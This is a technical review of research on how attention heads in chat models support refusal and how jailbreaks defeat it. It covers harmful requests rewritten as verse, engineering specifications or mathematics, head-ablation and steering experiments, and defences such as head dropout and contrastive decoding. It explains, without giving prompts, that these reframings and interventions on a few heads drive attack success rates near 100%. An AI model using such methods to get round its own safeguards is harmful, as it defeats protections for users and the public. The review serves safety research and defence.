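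The researchers recorded attention while Qwen3 14B wrote the first 50 tokens of each answer. At every step, they noted how much weight the model gave to each token of the prompt. The model has 40 layers with 40 heads each, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 8 million weights (50 × 40 × 40 × 100), and a longer prompt produces more. To compare prompts of different lengths, they reduced these weights in four steps:

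1. In each layer, they kept only the largest weight that any of the 40 heads gave to a prompt token.
2. They averaged these maximum weights over three stretches of the answer: the first 17 tokens, the next 17 and the last 16.
3. They averaged over the layers in each of the four groups described earlier, which contain 1, 4, 2 and 33 layers.
4. They averaged over prompt tokens of the same kind. The six kinds are figurative language, the harmful request, neutral scene-setting, technical terms, function words such as "the" and "of", and punctuation.

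Three stretches, four layer groups and six kinds of token give 72 features. With $T_p$ for the answer tokens in stretch $p$, $L_c$ for the layers in group $c$ and $S_g$ for the prompt tokens of kind $g$, each feature is

$$f_{p,c,g} = \frac{1}{|T_p|\,|L_c|\,|S_g|} \sum_{t \in T_p}\ \sum_{l \in L_c}\ \sum_{j \in S_g} \max_h \alpha_{tj}^{(l,h)}$$

For example, a prompt might have two commas and a layer might have three heads. If the heads give the first comma weights of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.10, and the second 0.20, 0.10 and 0.02, the maximum weights are 0.30 for the first comma and 0.20 for the second, and their average is 0.25. Each punctuation feature is the average of such values over a group of layers and a stretch of answer tokens.

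A token can belong to more than one kind, so a technical term inside the harmful request affects both the technical and the harmful features. Judge models marked the figurative, harmful and technical words, and fixed rules assigned the rest.

### What the features predict

Sorokoletova and colleagues trained linear probes on the 72 features. Each probe multiplies every feature by a learned coefficient and predicts one of two classes from the sum. One probe predicted whether a prompt was prose or verse. Two more predicted whether the answer was safe or unsafe, one for prose prompts and one for poems. The researchers also trained a small neural network and a support vector classifier, which can use more complicated combinations of features.

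| Prediction | Linear probe | Neural network | Support vector classifier | AUC of linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose or verse | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0.997 |
| Safe or unsafe answer to prose | 67.3% | 63.8% | 60.1% | 0.709 |
| Safe or unsafe answer to verse | 65.8% | 67.1% | 65.4% | 0.722 |

The last column is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the probe ranks a random prompt from one class above a random prompt from the other. Guessing gives 0.5. All the figures come from prompts outside the training data. For the format probe, the researchers kept the prose and verse versions of each request together when they divided the data, so the probe could not score well by matching a test prompt to its other version in the training data.

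The linear safety probes beat simple baselines by about 17 percentage points for prose and 13 for verse. Guessing would be right half the time for prose, because the researchers used equal numbers of safe and unsafe answers. For verse, always predicting "safe" would be right for 637 of 1,200 poems, or 53%. The difference between the two improvements is not meaningful, because the prose result varied between test splits with a standard deviation of 8.7 points.

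The more flexible classifiers hardly improved on the linear probes, which suggests that the 72 features do not contain a strong nonlinear safety signal. Safe and unsafe cases also overlap throughout a plot of the features' main directions of variation, where the poems form a compact cluster and the prose prompts spread much more widely.

The two tasks also relied on largely different features. Attention to figurative language helped identify verse, especially in the sixth and seventh layers and early in the answer. Punctuation and function words had the largest coefficients, and more attention to either indicated prose. In the safety probes, attention to the harmful request mattered most in both formats, but the role of other features depended on the format. For instance, more attention to technical terms predicted safe answers to poems but unsafe answers to prose.

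Sorokoletova and colleagues argue that verse changes how the model processes a prompt, largely independently of whether the model detects the harm. They conclude that verse's success in bypassing refusal is not due to the model failing to recognize it as verse. They suspect that much of the safety-relevant computation happens in the MLP layers and the residual stream.

The weak safety probes are evidence against the simplest attention-based explanation, that the model answers a poem because it attends too little to the harmful words. If that were so, attention to those words should have separated the poems the model answered from those it did not, but it did so only slightly. Attention to the harmful words was still important in both safety probes, so it may have a smaller effect, and the features are too coarse to rule out a larger one.

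### Length and lost detail

The 98.5% accuracy may reflect length rather than poetic style, because the poems were on average 3.3 times longer than the prose. Averaging over tokens of the same kind does not correct for this. If a model spread its attention evenly over the prompt, each token would get a weight of 0.033 in a 30-token request and 0.010 in a 99-token poem. A probe could then identify almost every poem from its lower weights, even though only length had affected them. The length explanation also fits the finding that more attention to punctuation and function words pointed to prose.

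The token labels could also help the probe because many plain requests contain no figurative language. The features for figurative language may therefore be empty for prose and filled for verse, regardless of where the model attends. Dropping those features and lengthening the prose with neutral text would show how much of the probe's accuracy depends on style.

These problems matter less for the safety probes, which compare prompts in the same format. The probes were still wrong about a third of the time, even though their features cover the first 50 tokens of the answer and should differ between a refusal and harmful instructions, if only because the model is writing different text. This may be partly because "safe" includes harmless answers that aren't refusals. The four steps also probably discard too much information.

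If one head gives the harmful words less weight in a poem and an unrelated head gives them more, the maximum over heads may not change. If the harmful words get an extra weight of 0.33 in only one of the last 33 layers, the feature rises by only 0.01. The researchers suggest examining the heads separately. Until someone does, the result for safety applies to these 72 features and not to attention as a whole.

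The study also did not change the model's attention to see whether refusal returned, so it could not show that attention affects refusal. Sorokoletova and colleagues propose looking for a direction in the model's internal vectors that corresponds to processing poetry, then weakening it to see whether harmful requests in literary form succeed less often.

All the results come from one model with 14 billion parameters. The researchers expect other models to behave similarly because literary attacks work on so many of them. But models can fail on the same prompts for different reasons, and reasoning models may work out a poem's meaning before answering or refusing.

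### Form and vocabulary

Rewriting a request as verse usually changes its words as well as its form. To separate these changes, Sorokoletova and colleagues edited 30 pairs of prose requests and poems, adding or removing one poetic device at a time. On average, each edit changed whether the answer was safe in about 16% of cases. Removing rhyme, for example, made the answers to 5 of the 30 poems safe, and adding rhyme to the prose made 7 answers unsafe. In all 7 cases, however, the edit had also changed explicitly harmful vocabulary, and the researchers attribute the effect to that.

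No single poetic device was necessary or sufficient. Of the changes the researchers tested individually, only those to explicitly harmful vocabulary consistently affected safety. They conclude that literary prompts succeed by combining unusual form with less explicit wording. With 30 pairs, though, an effect of 16% is about five answers, and the study does not report how many answers would have changed after an equally large edit that preserved style and meaning.

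Vocabulary could also affect refusal without changing attention weights. A head might attend equally to a figurative phrase and an explicit term, but copy a weaker harm signal from the figurative phrase. This difference would not appear in the 72 features, which include the weights but not the copied vectors.

Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, altered the spelling of harmful words and found a comparable mismatch in five small models. In every model, the rank correlation between attention magnitudes and the loss of the refusal signal was below 0.3.

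### Engineering specifications

For code, the most detailed measurements concern requests for harmful programs. *SpecCloak* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 104 such tasks on five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models refused 74% to 100% of the plain requests, but only 0% to 9% of the same tasks rewritten as engineering specifications that kept the explicit risk words. Vocabulary alone can't explain this drop. In the verse study, however, vocabulary was the only individual change with a consistent effect. The models refused none of the harmless requests in either form.

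In a version of the specifications without the risk words, 53 of Mistral's 104 answers were degenerate text, such as broken or repetitive output. A low refusal rate therefore does not mean that all the other answers were harmful programs.

The requested output matters too. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* distinguishes requests for harmful information from requests for a program that would do the harm.

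This 2026 review cites an unpublished benchmark by the same researchers, in which thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests for information but fewer of the matching requests for programs. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. Both kinds of request can be written as ordinary sentences, so a model may refuse less because of what it has to produce, whatever the format of the prompt. In the specification study, however, the plain requests also asked for programs, and the models still refused most of them.

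To see what changed inside the models, Chen and colleagues first looked for a direction in the internal vectors that corresponds to producing code. They took harmless functions and asked the models to write, copy, explain or review each one. Writing and copying produce code, while explaining and reviewing produce prose. The difference between the average vectors for these two groups gives a code-output direction:

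$$u_C \propto \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar h_{\text{write}} + \bar h_{\text{copy}} - \bar h_{\text{explain}} - \bar h_{\text{review}}\big)$$

Each $\bar h$ is the average vector at the last token of the prompt, after the final layer. The researchers then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the vectors of the harmful requests. A positive shift means the specifications aligned more closely with code output than the plain requests did.

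They also used direct logit attribution to measure how much each attention head directly raises or lowers the scores of 35 tokens typical of code. The table gives the percentage of heads whose contribution changed significantly. The form column compares plain requests with specifications, both without the risk words. The vocabulary column compares specifications with and without those words.

| Model | Plain requests refused | Specifications refused | Shift towards code output | Heads changed by form | Heads changed by vocabulary |
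|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 100% | 0% | +0.16 | 87% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 0% | +0.35 | 83% | 61% |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 1% | +0.22 | 85% | 44% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 0% | +0.49 | 86% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 9% | +0.12 | 84% | 61% |

All five models shifted towards code output, but the size of the shift did not correspond to the drop in refusal. Qwen2.5 (a shift of 0.16) and Qwen3 (0.49) both went from refusing everything to refusing nothing. Comparing sizes across models is risky, though, because each model has its own code-output direction.

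In a control on 16 harmless tasks, asking for code without an explanation raised the alignment with this direction by 0.17 to 0.49, while changing the layout of the prompt changed it by at most 0.025. The direction therefore mainly reflects the kind of answer a prompt asks for. The shift on harmful requests is better evidence that the models were preparing to write code than that they had reacted to a prompt that looked like a specification.

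A high percentage of changed heads does not mean the changes were large, because the statistical test detects even a small change if it is consistent across the 104 tasks. Changing the vocabulary alone affected 40% to 61% of heads. The heads also changed in both directions. When both form and vocabulary changed, 355 heads in Qwen2.5 contributed more to code tokens and 337 contributed less. In Llama 3 the numbers were 450 and 448. These counts alone do not show whether the overall push towards code grew, because a few large increases could outweigh many small decreases.

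An attention head's contribution depends on both where it attends and what it copies, so changed contributions are not evidence that the models attended less to the harmful part of the request.

The models also represented the specifications differently from harmless requests. In Qwen3, the average vector for harmful plain requests was at a distance of 715 from the average for harmless ones, while the average for specifications without the risk words was 951 from it. Some of that distance must come from differences in form unrelated to safety, but it makes it less likely that the model answered because its representations of the specifications resembled those of harmless requests.

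Chen and colleagues also calculated the average difference between the models' internal vectors for specifications and for plain requests. They then added this difference to the internal vectors while the models processed plain requests from a separate set of tasks. At the reported settings, none of the five models refused any of these requests. The difference therefore includes something that can affect refusal.

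But this added direction contains every difference between the prompts, including their length and context, and is not the same as the code-output direction. Random directions of the same size sometimes had large effects too. In Llama 3, eight random directions each ended between 0 and 53 of 58 refusals. In Qwen3, a random direction ended 42 of 63, though much of the output was degenerate. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the shift towards code output as a possible explanation and do not claim that it causes the drop in refusal on unmodified models.

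### The shape of attention under code injection

Another approach describes the overall shape of an attention pattern without identifying the harmful tokens. Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) used it in *The Shape of Vulnerability* to study code injection, in which a prompt for a coding task also contains malicious instructions. They applied persistent homology, a method from topology that finds clusters, loops and cavities in a set of points.

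Tsai and colleagues treat tokens as points and define the distance between each pair as 1 minus the attention weight, averaged over both directions, so tokens that attend strongly to each other are close. They then raise a threshold from zero and connect any two tokens whose distance is below it. A loop appears when a chain of connections closes on itself, and it disappears when further connections fill it in. The loop's persistence is the difference between the thresholds at which it appears and disappears.

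For example, four tokens might form a ring in which each gives a weight of 0.4 to each neighbour and 0.1 to the token opposite, so neighbours are 0.6 apart and opposite tokens are 0.9 apart. A loop appears at a threshold of 0.6 and disappears at 0.9, so its persistence is 0.3. More equal weights would lower the persistence.

Tsai and colleagues compared 20 ordinary coding prompts with 20 injected ones in each model. In CodeBERT, a model trained on program code, the loops for injected prompts varied less in when they appeared and disappeared. The researchers call this topological compression and interpret it as a simpler, more rigid attention pattern.

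They also measured the bottleneck distance, which is the largest mismatch left after pairing up the loops from two prompts as closely as possible. The average distance between ordinary and injected prompts was 0.0092 for CodeBERT, 0.0061 for RoBERTa and 0.0048 for BERT, so attention changed most in CodeBERT, the model trained on code. But these figures lack a baseline, such as the distance between two ordinary prompts with different opening words. Injected and ordinary prompts began differently, and any change in wording may alter the loops.

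The paper's plots may also use a different distance from the one it defines, which would affect what a loop means. The paper defines distance as 1 minus the attention weight. Most attention weights are small, so most distances should be close to 1, but in a related experiment on BERT the paper reports loops that appear at a threshold of about 0.01.

The choice of models and tasks is a larger problem for the question of refusal. CodeBERT and RoBERTa have about 125 million parameters and are not chat models, so they do not refuse requests. The coding tasks were harmless, such as calculating a factorial, and both sets of prompts concerned code. The study is evidence that injected instructions change the shape of attention in small models, but it does not test what happens when someone rewrites a harmful sentence as code.

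### Harmful stories around harmless arithmetic

The closest measurements for mathematics come from *SAFEMATH* (2026). Basu, Mitra and colleagues rewrote the stories in about 1,920 school arithmetic problems to involve subjects such as violence or fraud, without changing the calculations. The wording is harmful but the task is not, so a good answer solves the arithmetic without repeating or elaborating on the story.

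The researchers then steered models towards safer answers. They paired safe and unsafe answers to the same questions, found the main direction in which the model's internal vectors differed between the two kinds of answer, and added it at every layer. In LlamaMath, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for mathematics, this raised accuracy on the reworded problems from 84.9% to 88.0%, a net gain of about 60 problems. To find out why safety steering helped with arithmetic, they used integrated gradients, which estimate how much each input word influenced the answer.

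After steering, the numbers in a problem had more influence on the answer. In problems where steering turned a wrong answer into a right one, the harmful words and the five tokens on either side of them had less influence. Basu and colleagues suggest that steering reduces the processing used by the model's internal safeguards and leaves more for the calculation.

Both findings are about influence on the output, not attention weights. A word's influence can fall even if no attention head attends to it less. The comparison is also between two versions of a model given the same prompts. A study of formats would instead give the same model two versions of a prompt.

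The result for harmful words is also limited to the cases that steering corrected. If the influence of those words fell just as much in problems that the model still got wrong, the drop would not explain the improvement. The window of five tokens on either side of a harmful word may also include ordinary parts of the story, so the measurement does not isolate the harmful words.

Even so, the study shows why a shift of attention away from harmful words does not by itself indicate whether a model is less safe. In an arithmetic problem with a violent story, the model should largely ignore the story, and doing so can improve its answer. In a request for help with violence, the same words describe what the user wants, and a model that ignores them may fail to refuse. An attention measure that counts alarming words without accounting for the task would not distinguish between these two cases.

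The opposite case, a harmful task in neutral mathematical language, matters most for refusal. Restating a harmful request entirely in mathematics makes attacks more successful, but no published study appears to have measured attention on such prompts. The SafeMath results don't cover this case, because its problems keep the alarming words but remove the harmful goal.

### Comparing plain text, mathematics and code

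Existing results are no substitute for a three-way comparison, because they come from different models, requests and measures. For example, a head's contribution to code tokens in Qwen2.5 is not measured on the same scale as the influence of a number in LlamaMath. Some evidence from harmless text, however, suggests that notation itself affects attention.

Some parts of a model's attention layers respond to notation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a model's weight matrices into smaller components and labels each one by the text that activates it. It identifies fourteen components in the attention output at one token in an early layer. Two seem to respond to unclosed brackets, and eight to angle brackets and similar markup. Two others are active more broadly on LaTeX, mathematics, code and foreign-language text. Nobody has tested whether these components affect refusal.

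Structured notation may also receive more attention than sentences with the same content. *The Structural Attention Tax* (2026) examined prompts that give a model facts to help it answer a question. The facts were written either as triples, such as (Paris, capital of, France), or as ordinary sentences. In Llama 3 8B, the sentences received 17% to 29% less attention than the triples. This difference probably comes from the notation, because sentences usually contain more tokens, and length alone would tend to increase their share of attention.

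If the same holds for requests, a model could attend more to a harmful request written as code than to the plain version and still answer it. Hu and colleagues observed the opposite change, a fall in attention, when they added text around an intact request. But the triples were harmless background facts, and a model may treat an instruction it has to carry out differently.

A study that measured attention in all three formats would also have to show that its measure responds to the request and not just to the notation. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tested a probe meant to read the content of encoded prompts from a model's internal vectors. The probe would have passed a standard statistical test for fourteen encodings, but only two held up when the researchers compared the results with those on text that was impossible to decode. They withdrew their attempt to explain refusal using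 the model's internals and reported only its behaviour. A similar control for mathematics and code would use prompts with the same symbols and layout but no recoverable request.

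## Which attention heads support refusal, and what happens to them when it fails?

In some small chat models, disabling a handful of the roughly one thousand attention heads makes the model answer many requests it would otherwise refuse. When a jailbreak succeeds, some of the heads that normally contribute to refusal stop doing so, while others stay active. Averaging over heads and layers, as in the verse study, could easily hide such changes. But different methods of ranking heads select different ones, and in some experiments removing the selected heads hardly affects refusal.

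### Disabling one head at a time

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, ranked heads by how much the model's predictions changed when they disabled each one. For a harmful request $q$ and a head $h$, the score is

$$\mathrm{Ships}(q, h) = \sum_t p(t \mid q)\, \ln \frac{p(t \mid q)}{p_{-h}(t \mid q)}$$

where $p$ gives the normal probability of each next token $t$, and $p_{-h}$ gives its probability with the head disabled. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to a token that opens a refusal and 0.1 to one that opens an answer. If disabling a head changes both to 0.5, the head scores 0.37. If disabling it instead raises the refusing token to 0.99, the head still scores 0.14, because the formula ignores the direction of the change. Zhou and colleagues assume that a large change usually favours answering, since the model already refuses almost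 every harmful request.

They disabled heads in two ways. Flattening shrinks a head's query or key matrix until every matching score is close to 0, so the head gives equal weight to all the tokens it can read. In the earlier example, "Cats", "chase" and "mice" would each get a third of the attention. The other method leaves the attention weights unchanged and shrinks the head's output to almost zero.

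Flattening the top-ranked head for each request raised Llama 2 7B's average attack success rate from 4% to 64% on three sets of plainly worded harmful requests, and Vicuna 7B's from 27% to 55%. The researchers also looked for heads that matter across many requests. They built a group one head at a time, each time adding the head that most changed the model's internal vectors on the whole set. Flattening a group of three gave an attack success rate of about 72% in Llama 2. Larger groups gave lower rates because the model began to write nonsense, which counted as a failed attack.

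Shrinking the output had a much weaker effect. The table shows the increase in the attack success rate against Llama 2, in percentage points, averaged over groups of one to five heads.

| Heads chosen for | Method | MaliciousInstruct requests | JailbreakBench requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole set | Flatten attention | +68 | +63 |
| The whole set | Shrink output | +2 | 0 |
| Each request | Flatten attention | +46 | +50 |
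| Each request | Shrink output | +22 | +30 |

The two methods' top ten heads also overlap little, so the rows do not compare the same heads. The difference is still large. A flattened head still writes to the residual stream, but it writes an average over the whole prompt, in which a few harmful words count for little. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these heads support refusal by picking out the harmful information, and suspect that shrinking an output does less damage because other parts of the model make up for the loss.

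Another experiment replaced the attention matrices of the safety-trained Llama 2 with those of its pretrained version and left everything else unchanged. The model still refused almost as reliably as before. This suggests that its heads learned to pick out the relevant information before safety training, and that safety training then taught the rest of the model to act on it.

### Ranking heads by what they write

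Huang and colleagues scored heads by how far their output at the last token points along the refusal direction $r$:

$$s_h = \frac{|o_h \cdot r|}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

If the refusal direction is (2, 0), a head with the output (3, 4) scores 3. A head with the output (−3, 4) also scores 3, even though it works against refusal, because the formula takes the absolute value. The formula also doesn't subtract the head's output on harmless prompts.

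For each of 50 harmful requests, Huang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring heads in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Removing a moderate number made harmful answers much more common. For example, with 50 of its 1,024 heads removed, Llama 3 8B gave a detailed answer to a request that it had refused. With around 200 heads removed, the models' answers became very short or incoherent. Qwen 7B replied that it was not sure what the user meant in 4% of cases with 100 heads removed and 46% with 200. The researchers attribute these replies to confusion rather than a return of refusal.

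Many of the same heads ranked near the top for all 50 requests. They were mostly in the middle and upper layers, whereas Zhou and colleagues found theirs mainly in early layers. Both findings can be right, because the refusal direction usually forms only in the middle layers. An early head may not write along that direction itself but still supply information that later heads turn into a refusal.

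The combined score of the top eight heads was consistently lower on jailbreak prompts than on the original requests. Different attacks weakened different heads, and one attack raised the score of one head while lowering the total.

### Training that spreads refusal across heads

If refusal depends on few heads, an attack only has to interfere with those few. Huang and colleagues therefore trained models with attention head dropout, which switches off each head at random with a probability of 0.5 and doubles the output of the rest. This favours models in which several heads can each support refusal. A refusal that relied on one head would fail half the time, but if any one of eight heads were enough, it would fail only when all eight were off, or once in 256 times.

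The researchers trained the model with dropout on 256 harmful instructions, using its own responses as the training examples. They also trained it on ordinary instructions without dropout to preserve its general abilities. Afterwards, harmful answers increased much more slowly as they removed heads. The table gives the range of harmful answers across four attack methods and the rate of wrong refusals on harmless questions that sound dangerous.

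| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Wrong refusals before | Wrong refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38–100% | 0–0.7% | 79.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74–100% | 0–1.3% | 62.6% | 60.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 81–100% | 0–2% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 75–100% | 0.7–21% | 14.5% | 13.3% |

Most scores on seven tests of general ability changed by less than 2 points. The wrong refusals show that the models did not simply become more cautious.

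The table compares the new models with the originals, which had no extra safety training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the additional training examples rather than from dropout. Training a model on the same examples with all heads switched on would separate the two effects.

### Tracing the refusal direction back to earlier heads

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin and colleagues looked for early heads that contribute to refusal indirectly. They started from the refusal direction in a middle layer, layer 12 in Llama 3 8B and layer 14 in Llama 2 7B, and worked backwards. Their method uses a basic property of matrices:

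$$\langle W x,\, r \rangle = \langle x,\, W^{\top} r \rangle$$

If a head multiplies its input $x$ by $W$, the output's dot product with $r$ equals the input's dot product with $W^{\top} r$. For example, let $W$ turn $(a, b)$ into $(2b, a)$, and let $r$ be $(1, 0)$. The input $(1, 3)$ becomes $(6, 1)$, whose dot product with $r$ is 6. $W^{\top} r$ is $(0, 2)$, and its dot product with $(1, 3)$ is also 6. The researchers can therefore calculate the contribution along $r$ from the input, before the head has processed it.

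They repeated this step for every head in every layer, down to the first:

$$r^{(l-1)} = \sum_h \big(W_V^{(l,h)}\big)^{\top} \big(W_O^{(l,h)}\big)^{\top} r^{(l)}$$

This gives each head its own version of the refusal direction. A head's activation score is the dot product of its output with that version, measured at the end of the instruction.

The trace is approximate because it leaves out MLP layers and the normalising steps between layers, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge. The published formula also omits the direct path through the residual stream, which carries a head's output past later layers unchanged. The scores can therefore identify candidate heads, but evidence that these heads matter has to come from changing them.

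### Heads that fall silent and heads that stay active

Yin and colleagues compared each head's scores on harmless instructions, on harmful requests that the model refused, and on jailbreak versions of those requests that it answered. To decide whether a head responded differently to two sets, they calculated how much the two distributions of scores overlap:

$$\mathrm{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(x),\, p_2(x)\big)\, dx$$

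Suppose a head scores low on 80% of harmless prompts and high on 20%, but scores low on 30% of harmful prompts and high on 70%. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The researchers treated any overlap below 0.5 as a real difference.

They first kept the heads that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, then divided these by what happened under a successful jailbreak.

| Score under a successful jailbreak | Llama 3 8B (416 heads analysed) | Llama 2 7B (480 heads analysed) |
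|---|---|---|
| Falls | 21 | 20 |
| Rises | 17 | 19 |
| Changes little | 80 | 43 |

Yin and colleagues call the heads whose scores fell adversarially compromised heads, and more than 60% of them are in the first four layers. The heads whose scores rose, which they call safety-aligned heads, are mostly in layers 5 to 12. Together with the large group of heads whose scores stayed stable, these results show that a successful jailbreak leaves much of the activity associated with refusal in place. The number of falling and rising heads depends on the cutoff. For Llama 3, a cutoff of 0.4 gives 7 falling and 8 rising heads, and 0.6 gives 45 and 51.

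From about 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the researchers kept only those that succeeded where the plain request had failed. This left 378 pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3, which they describe as a rate of 2% to 3%. The results therefore apply to the rare attacks that defeat these models, and they don't show whether the same early heads also become inactive in attacks that fail. If they do, their inactivity can't explain why some attacks succeed and others fail.

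### Output without a change in attention

A head's output can fall even if its attention does not move. Yin and colleagues split each head's score into contributions from individual tokens. For token $k$ the contribution is

$$z_k = \alpha_k\, \frac{\langle v_k, r_v \rangle - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the attention weight on the token, $v_k$ is its value vector, and $r_v$ is the head's version of the refusal direction. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from harmless prompts.

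Suppose a head gives half its attention to a harmful request and half to neutral text. The fraction in the formula is 2 for the request and 0 for the neutral text, so the head's score is 1. If an attacker replaces the neutral text with text whose fraction is −2, the score drops to 0. The request still gets half the attention, so its attention rate is 1, but the head no longer contributes to refusal.

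The measurements resemble this example. The tokens of the original request contributed about equally to the falling and the rising heads, so the difference came from the added text, whose median contribution was about −1.5 in the falling heads and +1.5 in the rising ones. In the early heads, the added text therefore supplied a signal of the opposite sign, rather than only drawing attention away from the request. This supports the view that added text can itself favour answering, although dilution may still play a part, because each contribution also depends on the attention weight.

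The same result makes the heads whose scores rose under attack harder to interpret. Yin and colleagues regard them as a source of lasting information about harm, but their extra activity came mainly from the added text rather than the harmful request. These heads may react to something suspicious in that text, or the text's contribution may happen to align with the refusal direction for another reason. The heads whose scores hardly changed are arguably better evidence that information about harm survives.

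### The test on eight heads

Yin and colleagues tested whether the early heads affect refusal, using plainly worded harmful requests that the models refused. They subtracted a fixed multiple of each head's refusal direction from its output, doing this in a growing number of the falling heads.

| Model | 8 falling heads | All falling heads | Same number of random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 99.5% | 4.0% |
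| Llama 2 7B | 81.6% | 83.7% | 10.2% |

The figures are attack success rates, which were about 0% before the change. Sample answers stayed coherent and on topic, so the models had not simply broken down. However, the researchers did not fully test the models' abilities.

This is strong evidence that interfering with a few early heads is enough to defeat refusal in these two models. But subtracting the refusal direction can do more than remove a head's contribution to refusal. If the head's component along that direction is 0.5 and the researcher subtracts 0.8, the remaining −0.3 pushes against refusal. The test therefore doesn't show that the model needs these heads to refuse. A change to an early head can also grow through the many layers that follow, so random heads from the same early layers would be a stricter control than random heads from any layer.

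The token contributions show that jailbreak text lowers the output of the same heads, so real jailbreaks plausibly work partly by this route. Yin and colleagues do not claim that it is the only one.

The test on the rising heads gave a weaker result. When the researchers suppressed them during successful jailbreaks, average activity in the middle layers fell by only 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3, so these heads are one of several sources of that activity. The jailbreaks had already lowered it by 44% and 28%, respectively, compared with the plain requests.

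What remains is still useful for detection. A training-free detector that combines internal values from Gemma 2B's most informative heads reached an F1 score of 0.976 on SALAD-Bench, which includes attacks. Treating the same model's refusals as a detector gave only 0.270.

### Heads that compete with refusal

Some heads lower the chance of refusal. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, studied one type of jailbreak in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They ranked heads by how much each one's output mattered to the difference between a refused and an answered prompt, then zeroed the outputs of the top ten, one head at a time. They called a head a safety head if removing it raised the attack success rate, and a continuation head if removing it lowered the rate. They chose the second name because they think these heads help the model continue any text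 it is given, a tendency that comes from pretraining.

Amplifying the heads had the opposite effect to removing them. The table shows attack success in Llama 2 after the researchers multiplied the outputs of three heads by five.

| Requests | Unchanged | Three safety heads amplified | Three continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
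| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

Effects in both directions are better evidence than ablation alone, because general damage is unlikely to make a model refuse more when one set of heads is changed and answer more when another set is changed. But each answer was limited to 32 tokens, so the judge assessed little more than the opening.

Safety heads seem to have different functions in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. Deng and colleagues asked both models to judge whether requests were harmful, using a format in which the correct reply to a harmful request was an acceptance. In Llama 2, removing the safety heads cut the share of harmful requests it identified from 89.0% to 51.5%, and amplifying them fivefold raised it to 96.2%. In Qwen2.5, removing them left the share at 97.1%, but amplifying them lowered it to 44.6%. The researchers conclude that the heads help Llama 2 to recognise harm but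 mainly produce the refusal in Qwen2.5, where amplifying them makes the model refuse even when it should accept. The Qwen2.5 result could also reflect damage from such strong amplification.

They then used both groups in a defence. At each step of the answer, they calculated the logits three times: normally, with the safety heads amplified, and with the continuation heads amplified. The final logits are

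$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{safety}} - z_{\text{cont}})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. In Qwen2.5, attack success on JailbreakBench fell from 36% to 9%, compared with 30% when the researchers used random heads. The cost was a drop from 72.5% to 61.6% on a test of following instructions. Training a copy of the model to imitate the corrected outputs kept the benefit, with 8% attack success, and restored the instruction score to 71.9%.

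### Late suppression in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so refusal can fail long after the model has read the request. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a linear probe to predict from a model's internal vectors whether it would refuse, then applied the probe to every token of the reasoning. In models with weak safety training, the predicted probability of refusal rose and levelled off while the model reasoned, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which are fixed template tokens that mark the end of the reasoning. Models that refused reliably showed little or no drop.

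To find the cause of the drop, the researchers fed the probe the output of one head at a time, measured at the point where the drop occurred. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, strongly lowered the refusal score. Removing the 3% of heads that lowered it most brought the attack success rate below 10%. Before the removal, two of the models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, had rates of 31% and 32% on JailbreakBench.

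Unlike the early heads in the Llama models, these heads interfere with refusal while they are active, so removing them strengthens refusal. However, the probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary chats, so it may partly detect the topic rather than an approaching refusal. Incoherent answers, like refusals, also lower the attack success rate. The researchers limited this problem by keeping the size of the outputs stable and by removing no more than 3% of heads when they tested full answers.

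They also trained the two models on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000. This reduced attack success on JailbreakBench to 5% and 3%, nearly as low as training on the full set. The models evidently needed little new information about what is harmful, which fits the idea that they had already detected the harm and lost the refusal at the end.

### Why removing heads sometimes changes nothing

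*Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) removed up to 20 of the heads that attended most to the system prompt in each of three models. At most one of each model's 39 to 50 refusals turned into an answer. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* found no head or attention layer in Qwen2.5 1.5B whose removal selectively ended refusal. Broader removal made the model write the same kind of nonsense for harmful and harmless prompts.

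The findings probably conflict partly because the heads were chosen differently. A head can attend strongly to the system prompt even if refusal doesn't depend on what it copies from there. Chat models can also refuse plainly harmful requests without a system prompt, so the heads that attend to it most may not be the ones that detect harm. Zhou et al. and Huang et al. instead chose heads by their effect on the model's predictions or by what they wrote along the refusal direction.

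Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, studied how Qwen3 8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B go from detecting a politically sensitive or harmful topic to refusing. In Qwen3, a head in layer 17 appears to act as a gate that starts this process, and later heads amplify the signal. The gate ranked only 292nd of 1,152 heads by direct effect on the output, but when Frank removed it, five of the six later heads tested contributed less. Ranking heads by direct effect could therefore easily miss the gate while finding the amplifiers. On politically sensitive prompts, the gate attended to the sensitive word, while the amplifiers attended mostly to formatting, so a ranking by attention to meaningful words might find the gate but miss the amplifiers.

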